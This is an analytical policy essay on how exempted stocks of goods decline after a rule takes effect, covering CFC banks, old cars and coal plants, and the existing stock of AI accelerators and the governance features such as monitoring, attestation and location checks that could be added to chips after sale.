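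In the truck example, a charge of $3,350 on each surplus truck would cancel the gain from buying six months early. But officials would have to decide which trucks were surplus, and a company could say it needed them all. A tax is easier to collect on gas in a few large warehouses than on magazines in thousands of homes. It would also have to be very high to cancel the benefit of having something that nobody will be able to buy later.

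## How long exempt stock keeps mattering

However much people buy before a deadline, exempt goods matter only while they survive and can still do harm. The simplest estimate assumes that a fixed share of the remaining stock disappears each year. If the stock starts at *S* units and the retirement rate is *d*, then after *t* years

units left = *S* × e^(−*dt*)

where e is about 2.718. Half the units are gone after 0.69 ÷ *d* years, and 90% after 2.3 ÷ *d* years. At a rate of 10% a year, it takes 23 years to lose 90% of the stock. At 2% a year, it takes 115.

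The retirement rate usually matters more than a rush to buy, because halving the rate doubles the time the exempt stock takes to shrink to any given size. Early purchases that add 10% to the stock extend that time by about one year at a 10% retirement rate and by nearly five years at 2%.

### When the rate isn't constant

Many machines wear out at a typical age. Suppose refrigerators last exactly 15 years and people bought the same number every year before a ban. One-fifteenth of the original stock then fails each year, and none is left after 15 years. A constant failure rate among surviving refrigerators, with the same average life, would leave 37% of the original stock running after 15 years and 14% after 30.

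The formula can also overestimate how fast the exempt stock shrinks, especially at first. If owners bought most of their machines just before the deadline, very few will fail in the first decade, and then most will fail within a few years of each other.

If a stock mixes goods that disappear at different rates, its early losses overstate how quickly the rest will go. Suppose 100 tonnes of a gas are split equally between cooling equipment, which loses 15% of its gas a year, and insulating foam, which loses 2%. The combined loss in the first year is 8.5%. At that rate, 17 tonnes would remain after twenty years, but the actual amount would be 35 tonnes, nearly all of it in foam.

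### A shrinking share of a growing total

Old units can become a small part of the total even if few of them retire, because people keep buying new ones. If *r* is the share of old units that retire each year and *g* is the yearly growth of the total stock, then after *t* years

old units' share = ((1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + *g*))^*t*

Suppose a million units exist when a rule takes effect. The total then doubles every year, while 20% of the remaining old units retire each year. After three years there are 8 million units, of which 512,000, or about 6%, are old. The old units' share of the total has fallen by 94%, but their number by only 49%.

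Many harms depend on the number of old units rather than their share of the total. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer however much harmless refrigerant the world also has. If 100,000 of the old units were enough to do something dangerous, the owners would still have enough after ten years, even though only about one unit in 9,500 would be old. The share is a better guide when old units are dangerous only in comparison with new ones, as with a weapon that better defences have made ineffective.

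### Working, worth using and still harmful

The harm from an exempt item may stop before the end of its physical life (when it stops working) or its economic life (when it is no longer worth using), or it may continue much longer. American officials released old computers from export controls while the machines still ran, partly because ordinary computers had caught up with them. Cars usually pollute less in total near the end of their lives because their owners drive them less, though they may pollute more per mile.

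Much of the harm from CFCs comes after the equipment containing them has stopped working. A scrapped refrigerator releases its gas unless someone recovers it, and CFC-12 then stays in the air for about a century on average. Scrapping old refrigerators faster without recovering the gas would only cause the damage sooner.

### The CFCs still in old equipment

A chemical's "bank" is the amount still held in existing equipment, foams or containers. The Montreal Protocol doesn't prohibit leaks from banks. Policymakers let the banks remain because early analyses suggested they were too small to contribute much to ozone depletion, according to climatechange.ie's *Emissions of several ozone-depleting chemicals are larger than expected*.

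By 2014 this view had changed. NOAA's *Scientific Summary Chapter 5*, from that year's international ozone assessment, projected that over the next 35 years existing banks would damage the ozone layer more than future production would. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which hosts the assessments online.)

One way to estimate a bank is to subtract the amount of gas that has escaped from the total that companies reported producing. Researchers work out the escaped amount from measurements of the air, which requires knowing how quickly the gas breaks down there. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts*, showed how unreliable this method is. The CFC-11 bank would have been empty by 2010 if the gas lasts an average of 45 years in the air, but would still have held nearly a million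 tonnes if it lasts about 63 years.

Small errors in reported production matter almost as much. If companies had made 5% more CFC-11 than they reported, the bank in 2011 would have been about 50% larger. Suppose companies reported making 100 tonnes and 90 have escaped. The bank seems to be 10 tonnes, but if they made 105, it is 15. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when they subtract a country's past losses of plutonium from its past production.

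The other traditional method is an inventory, in which researchers count the equipment sold and apply a leakage rate to each type. The inventory method gave much larger banks than the subtraction did, but researchers checked its results only roughly against the air measurements.

Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. Their model calculates each year's bank from the previous one:

bank = (1 − *a*) × production + (1 − *b*) × last year's bank

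Total emissions are *a* × production plus *b* × last year's bank, where *a* is the share of new production that escapes almost immediately, for example from spray cans, and *b* is the share of the existing bank that escapes in a year. The researchers gave each input a plausible range from published data, ran the model with many combinations, and gave more weight to those that matched the emissions calculated from air measurements.

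The banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 proved larger than official assessments had suggested. One reason was that companies had probably made about 13% more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than those assessments assumed. Newer research also suggested that CFC-11 lasts longer in the air than previously thought. If so, smaller leaks can explain the measured concentrations, and more of the gas must still be in equipment. The 2018 assessment concluded that the CFC-12 bank was empty, but Lickley and colleagues found that a substantial amount was probably left.

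*Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten chemicals. Its central estimates of past production exceeded the reported figures by 9% for CFC-12 and by as much as 50% for halon 1211, which is used in fire extinguishers. Uncertainty about how long halon 1211 lasts in the air may explain part of the larger gap.

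Companies and governments can easily miss some production, and the reported totals leave out gas that leaks during manufacturing. The researchers expected overreporting only in the base year for the treaty's reduction targets, because a high figure for that year made later cuts easier.

The 2022 study also tested whether equipment retires at a fixed age. In its main model, owners scrap equipment over a range of years, so a steady rate of loss works reasonably well. When the researchers instead assumed that all equipment of one type was dismantled at the same age, the estimated CFC-11 bank in 2020 was about 25% larger but shrinking faster. For CFC-12, a fixed age produced a dip in emissions that doesn't appear in the air measurements. The HCFC-22 bank hardly changed. A constant rate therefore seems a better approximation than a single age for these chemicals, although it hides large differences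 between types of equipment.

### What the banks cost

To estimate the effect on the ozone layer, the 2020 study calculated when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over Antarctica would return to their 1980 level. If the banks keep leaking, this would happen in 2080. If governments had recovered and destroyed all the banks in 2020, it would have happened in 2074, or in 2067 if they had done so in 2000.

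The banks, meaning the CFCs still held in old equipment and foam, are also a climate problem because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. From 2020 to 2100 they could release the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The banks that existed in 2000 had already released the equivalent of about 25 billion tonnes by 2020.

The six years are an upper limit on what governments could have gained by acting in 2020, since nobody could recover all the gas. Much of the CFC-11 is in foam inside buildings, where it is hard to reach and may still be saving energy. The gas in larger refrigeration systems and fire extinguishers is easier to collect. Twenty years of leaks had cut the possible gain by more than half, from thirteen years in 2000.

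The most common old goods may not be the most harmful. HCFCs make up about 77% of the banked chemicals by weight, according to Lickley and colleagues, but CFC-11, CFC-12 and the halons account for about 92% of the banks' potential damage to the ozone layer.

New violations can add to a bank. The rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012 was too large to have come from the known banks alone, which supports the evidence of illegal production. The 2020 study estimated that about a fifth of this unreported CFC-11 escaped immediately. The rest went into products, mostly foam, and added about 140,000 tonnes to the bank, which will keep leaking long after the illegal production has stopped.

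Uncertainty about the banks also makes violations harder to detect. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reported that scientists couldn't tell whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had ended, because they knew too little about leaks from banks and had too few monitoring stations. An uncounted exempt stock can therefore hide new production, even if nobody passes off new material as old.

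The 2022 assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. That date isn't directly comparable with those in the 2020 study, which are for chlorine and bromine, because greenhouse gases also affect ozone. The executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

Exemptions for continuing activities can cause delays of a similar size. The treaty still allows factories to make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because its members assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Unlike emissions from a bank, feedstock emissions won't run down by themselves. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that they could delay recovery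 outside the polar regions by about seven years (range six to eleven).

Governments are now paying more attention to the chemicals left in old equipment. The treaty's Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries inventory used or unwanted chemicals and plan their disposal, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members approved another technology for destroying concentrated CFCs, the Ozone Secretariat reported. These efforts come sixteen years after the worldwide phase-out, and much of the gas that was easiest to collect has presumably escaped.

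### Comparing lifetimes

The times in the table vary widely. The CFC figures come from the yearly losses in the 2022 study. The car figure comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that compiles transport statistics. It put the median life of American cars at 16.9 years for 1990 models, up from 12.5 years for 1980 models.

| Good | Time until half is gone | What happens to the harm | Source |
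|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in spray cans and similar products | Less than 2 years | Continues for decades after the gas escapes | Lickley and colleagues, 2022 |
| CFCs in most cooling equipment | About 3–7 years, at a loss of 10–20% a year | The same | Lickley and colleagues, 2022 |
| CFCs in insulating foam | Up to about 34 years, at a loss of 2% a year | The same | Lickley and colleagues, 2022 |
| American cars, 1990 models | About 17 years from new | Falls as owners drive them less, and mostly ends at scrapping | Oak Ridge |
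| Carved ivory | No measured rate; Britain still allows sales of some pieces made before 1947 | Lasts while old pieces can disguise new ones | British ivory rules |
| Plutonium-239 | About 24,100 years | Lasts until someone destroys it or makes it unusable | Radioactive half-life |

A government that exempts existing plutonium or ivory can hardly rely on waiting for the stock to disappear. It has to guard or track the material indefinitely, or remove it some other way. Exemptions suit cars much better, although cars now last longer than they once did. Better manufacturing probably explains much of that change, but regulation can also keep old cars on the road.

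### How an exemption keeps old goods in use

A rule that applies only to new goods can make owners wait longer to scrap their old ones. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described this effect in a 1982 study of American car emission standards. The standards made new cars more expensive, so some people kept their old cars or bought used ones instead. This raised the price of used cars and made more of them worth repairing. Gruenspecht calculated that tightening the standards for 1981 models could increase total emissions for the first few years, because the old cars that stayed on the road were much dirtier than the new ones.

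Suppose an old car is worth $3,000 in working order and $500 as scrap. When it breaks down, its owner should pay up to $2,500 to repair it. If a new rule raises the price of working used cars by 10%, the owner should pay up to $2,800. Every such car that needs a repair costing between $2,500 and $2,800 is now repaired instead of scrapped.

Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem measured this Gruenspecht effect in 2015, using American records of used-car prices and registrations. Petrol prices affect the value of inefficient cars more than that of efficient ones, so the researchers could compare how scrapping responded to changes in value. When the value of used cars rose by 10%, owners scrapped about 7% fewer. If owners normally scrapped 5% of their old cars each year, that rise in value would reduce the rate to 4.65%, and 62% of the cars would be left after ten years instead of 60%.

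Even a difference that small adds up across the whole fleet. Jacobsen and van Benthem simulated stricter fuel-economy standards and found that delayed scrapping would cancel 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings. The standards would still achieve most of those savings, so the Gruenspecht effect is a reason to expect less from an exemption, but not to reject it. The effect could be much stronger where a law bans new goods completely, because the price of old ones can then rise many times over, as it did for registered machine guns.

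The Clean Air Act's exemption for existing coal plants gave American utilities a similar reason to keep old plants running instead of building cleaner ones. GAO reported in 2012 that generating units in service by 1978 produced 45% of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75% of the sulfur dioxide from fossil-fuel units. This group includes most of the plants Congress exempted and some newer ones.

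These figures show how long the old plants lasted, but not how much the exemption contributed. Coal was cheap, and replacing a working power plant is expensive under any rules. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue tried to separate these causes in a 1993 study of 44 utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that regulation had led utilities to keep older equipment, but that the extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Their data end before the decades when many of these plants would otherwise have closed, so the eventual effect may have been larger.

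An end date for the exemption can limit the Gruenspecht effect, because a repair then has less time to pay for itself. If an old machine saves its owner $800 a year, a $2,500 repair is worthwhile with five years left but not with two. But this works only if the owner believes the date is final. Canada has repeatedly extended its amnesty for banned rifles, and a machine owner who expects similar extensions has good reason to pay for the repair.

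## AI accelerators shipped before governance features existed

Companies have bought AI accelerators so fast that most of the world's stock, measured by computing power, is less than a year old. The research group Epoch AI estimates this stock from chipmakers' accounts and other public information, using a unit based on Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in late 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the year to November, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the January total would have grown to about 35 million by the end of November. These estimates are based on sales, so they may include chips that owners have since scrapped.

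Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 14% of the late-2026 total, date from before that year. Nearly all the Nvidia chips among them are from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, or earlier ones. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, reached high volumes only in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The newest, Vera Rubin, had no recorded sales by July 2026.

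Large computing clusters still contain many Hopper chips, although newer chips now bring in most of Nvidia's AI revenue. By January 2026 the H100, a Hopper model, brought in less than 10% of that revenue, while one Blackwell model, the B300, brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which tracks only some large clusters, found 460,904 Hopper chips in them, along with 41,208 A100s, the model the H100 replaced.

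About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### How much old capacity would remain

Good data on how long accelerators last are hard to find. Sales of the A100 dropped in 2023, so most of the A100s in Air Street's count are probably at least three years old. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts.

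A chip also remains in the stock if a data centre replaces it and someone else keeps using it. Epoch AI estimates that running all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. An operator short of electricity has a good reason to replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt, but a buyer with cheap power may still want the old ones.

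Suppose a rule on new chips took effect now and exempted all 35 million existing H100-equivalents. The next table applies the earlier formulas for a shrinking stock within a growing total, using assumed retirement rates. If 5% of the old chips were retired each year, half would be gone after 13.5 years. At 25%, half would be gone after 2.4 years, which seems too fast for chips on long contracts.

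| Retired each year | Years after the rule | Old capacity left, in millions of H100-equivalents | Share if the total grows 2.6× a year | Share if it grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 30.0 | 4.9% | 25% |
| 5% | 5 | 27.1 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 25% | 3 | 14.8 | 2.4% | 13% |
| 25% | 5 | 8.3 | 0.2% | 3% |

The faster growth rate is unlikely to last, because after five years the total would be 119 times today's. With slower growth, old chips remain a noticeable share for much longer. Even the lowest amount left, 8.3 million, is more than half of the world's stock in January 2026.

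### Pooling old chips, and getting more out of them

Slow connections limited what linked workstations could do in the 1990s. They limit accelerators less, since manufacturers design accelerators to work in large groups. An owner who sells old servers can sell the networking equipment with them, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

Training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 160,000 H100s for three months. That is 2% of the capacity in the table's lowest case.

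Such a cluster would need around 300 megawatts, so it would be hard to build in secret. It would also be difficult to assemble from chips held by thousands of small owners, because the chips must constantly exchange results during training. Running a finished model needs much less coordination, because separate groups of chips can serve different users.

Older chips make up a shrinking share of the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to November 2026, compared with 2.6 for raw computing power. The stock of chips from a year earlier therefore provides about 38% of today's raw computing power but only 22% of the capacity for agents.

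Better algorithms work in the other direction, by reducing the computation that a task needs. If they cut it by a factor of *a* each year, the useful capacity of an old stock after *t* years is

useful capacity = *S* × ((1 − *r*) × *a*)^*t*

where *S* is the original stock and *r* the share that owners retire each year. At a retirement rate of 25%, useful capacity grows whenever *a* is above 1.33. If algorithms halved the computation needed each year, the remaining quarter of the chips could do 7.6 times as much after five years as the whole stock could at the start.

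The value of *a* is uncertain and varies by task. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins may explain part of this, but *a* would exceed 1.33 even if algorithms accounted for only a small part of a ninefold fall. New chips benefit from the same algorithms, so old chips don't catch up, but they do become able to run workloads that once required the best hardware.

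### What can be added after the sale

Some governance features are only software. Data-centre operators install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence on their servers to report each chip's power use, temperature, faults and location. Nvidia says the program is read-only, so it can't change how a server runs. Nvidia first offered it as an option (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*).

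On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the program for neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) based outside the United States. It gave no start date and didn't list the models covered, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The program then covered just over 100,000 chips, far fewer than Air Street's partial count of Hopper chips.

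An authority also needs to know that the reports are genuine. In attestation, a chip measures its own firmware (its built-in software) and signs the result with a key stored on the chip. Nvidia's server then compares the result with the expected values. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper but offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. The same guide gives a one-line command to uninstall the program.

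Hopper's limits are partly due to software. Intel lists the H100 as supporting attestation for confidential computing, a mode that protects data while the chip processes it. Some older chips therefore already contain the necessary keys, and Nvidia might be able to use them more widely. Nvidia also still issues firmware for Hopper systems, and according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, owners who install version 1.8.0 or later can't go back to a version before 1.8.0. An update could add a feature permanently, but only if the owner installs it.

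A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so it is hard to pretend that a chip in China is in Singapore unless somebody has extracted its key. Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. The check can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

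| Feature | Hopper | Blackwell and newer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Available now | Available now |
| Attestation within that software | Not supported | Supported |
| Attestation for confidential computing | Supported on the H100 | Supported on the B200 |
| Timed location check | Possible in principle through software or firmware | The same |
| Tamper-proof limits on training runs, or licences | New or refitted hardware | New or refitted hardware |

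The last row includes the sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues proposed. Software can't supply an enclosure, so somebody would have to build it into new servers or visit each old one to fit it, and owners could refuse or hide some of their servers. An enclosure also protects little if the owner can run the same job on chips without one.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip features deals only partly with chips already sold. Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) proposed requiring location verification on accelerators before export, starting within 180 days of the law's passage. It also proposed requiring the Commerce Department to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

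In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a softer version to the annual defence bill. Commerce would have a year to write the rules. Exporters could comply through location checks, inspections at the customer's site, or regular statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware.

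Under the June version, the duty arises when somebody exports a chip, moves it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. This has different results for different existing chips:

- A chip in an American data centre is exempt for as long as it stays in the United States.
- An old chip that leaves the United States after the rules take effect is covered, whatever its age.
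- A chip already abroad is covered if its owner sells it to another user there.
- A chip already abroad that stays with its owner is not covered.

The cut-off therefore depends on when a chip moves rather than when it was made. This avoids the loophole for imported magazines in the 1994 gun law. It also gives foreign owners a reason to keep old chips, because selling them would bring them under the rules.

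Commerce would have a separate power to verify the location and ownership of any chip that "has been exported", and could keep a record of chips and their users. This seems to include chips sold before the law took effect. But the power to demand information for the record applies to people involved with chips "being exported", so it may not help Commerce find chips that were exported years ago. Commerce would still have its other enforcement powers.

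The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the requirements are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The softer text weakens the infeasibility objection, since companies could comply through inspections.

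Faisal reported that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the act in the defence bill, but it was not yet law. If it passed that month and Commerce used the full year, the rules would arrive about two and a half years after the act was first introduced. At recent growth rates, the world's stock would have grown more than tenfold in that time.

Rules on use can apply to old chips that have no governance features. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 16,000 points, so the limit is roughly 750 of them. Data centres already above the limit are exempt until 17 February 2027, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The exemption treats old and new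 chips alike, but officials still have to find out who is renting them.

### Comparing chips with earlier goods

Old air conditioners needed CFC refills, so the European Union could largely end their use by banning the refills. Accelerators need electricity and occasional repairs, but they keep working without further updates. Many owners do, however, depend on being able to buy more chips. Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates scarce chips, and it could presumably also insist that they enrol the chips they already have. This would give Nvidia no influence over smugglers or anyone else it can't legally supply.

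Ownership records should be much better for accelerators than they were for American gun magazines. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a government could trace many of them through invoices, customs forms and repair claims. But the records are probably worst for smuggled chips, which matter most, because a smuggler who gives a false destination leaves paperwork that is complete but misleading. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

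A key inside a chip is a better identifier than the serial number on a machine gun because it should be much harder to copy. Someone would have to extract the key from the chip, whereas a registered serial number can be stamped on another gun, as a dealer allegedly agreed to do in the Hunter case. However, a chip's identity can be verified only when the chip is switched on and connected, and the owner decides whether to connect it. The machine-gun freeze also relied on an existing register, and no government has a comparable one for accelerators.

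Governments would have far fewer owners to deal with than in a gun buyback, because five companies may own most of the world's accelerators. Many users wouldn't be directly involved, since Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the 29% of capacity that the five companies don't own is about 10 million H100-equivalents. The chips would also be expensive to buy back. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was about $152 billion in the three financial years to January 2025. Buying back the chips sold in that period at a quarter of their original price would cost $38 billion, and most of the stock is newer.

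Production records could give a better count of chips than nuclear inspectors usually have of uranium and plutonium, because chips are separate items made by a few manufacturers and nuclear material comes in bulk. Outside estimates are rougher, because Epoch AI has to divide Nvidia's revenue among chip models using estimated prices and executives' comments. A 5% error in a stock of 35 million H100-equivalents would be 1.75 million. That is two and a half times the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI had earlier listed as the largest known AI data centre.

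Manufacturers' records would remove much of that error but would show only how many chips were made. An owner could claim to have scrapped chips that it had hidden or sold, just as a state can exaggerate its losses of plutonium. Inspectors could ask owners to hand in the scrapped chips as proof. If an owner refused, inspectors couldn't reconstruct past use from the building that housed the chips, because chips leave behind nothing like the isotopes in a reactor's graphite.

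### Obsolescence or delay

One argument that the problem will solve itself is that old chips are a shrinking share of the total. At recent growth rates, today's stock would be less than 5% of the total in three years, and an even smaller share of the capacity for running agents. Companies competing to build the best models will want new chips, which could all have governance features. American officials repeatedly released old computers from export controls for a similar reason.

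This argument is strongest for risks that come only from the most advanced models, and much weaker for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon. A model with that ability doesn't become safer when better models appear, though better defences might reduce the harm. Improved algorithms also keep reducing the number of old chips needed to train or run such a model.

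Delay quickly enlarges the exempt stock. If capacity keeps growing at 2.6 times a year, waiting one more year would add 56 million H100-equivalents to today's 35 million. Shrinking the stock back to 35 million would then take more than three years at a 25% annual retirement rate, and almost nineteen years at 5%. The rush to buy trucks before the 2002 engine standard was far smaller, and this growth doesn't depend on anyone buying early.

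Delay matters more for some features than for others. Owners can install monitoring software on a Hopper chip years after buying it, and a Blackwell chip sold today can already prove its identity. A late rule on location reporting could therefore still cover many existing chips, at least where owners cooperate or a government can compel them. But a limit on training runs that relies on a sealed enclosure would require a physical refit of every server sold without one.
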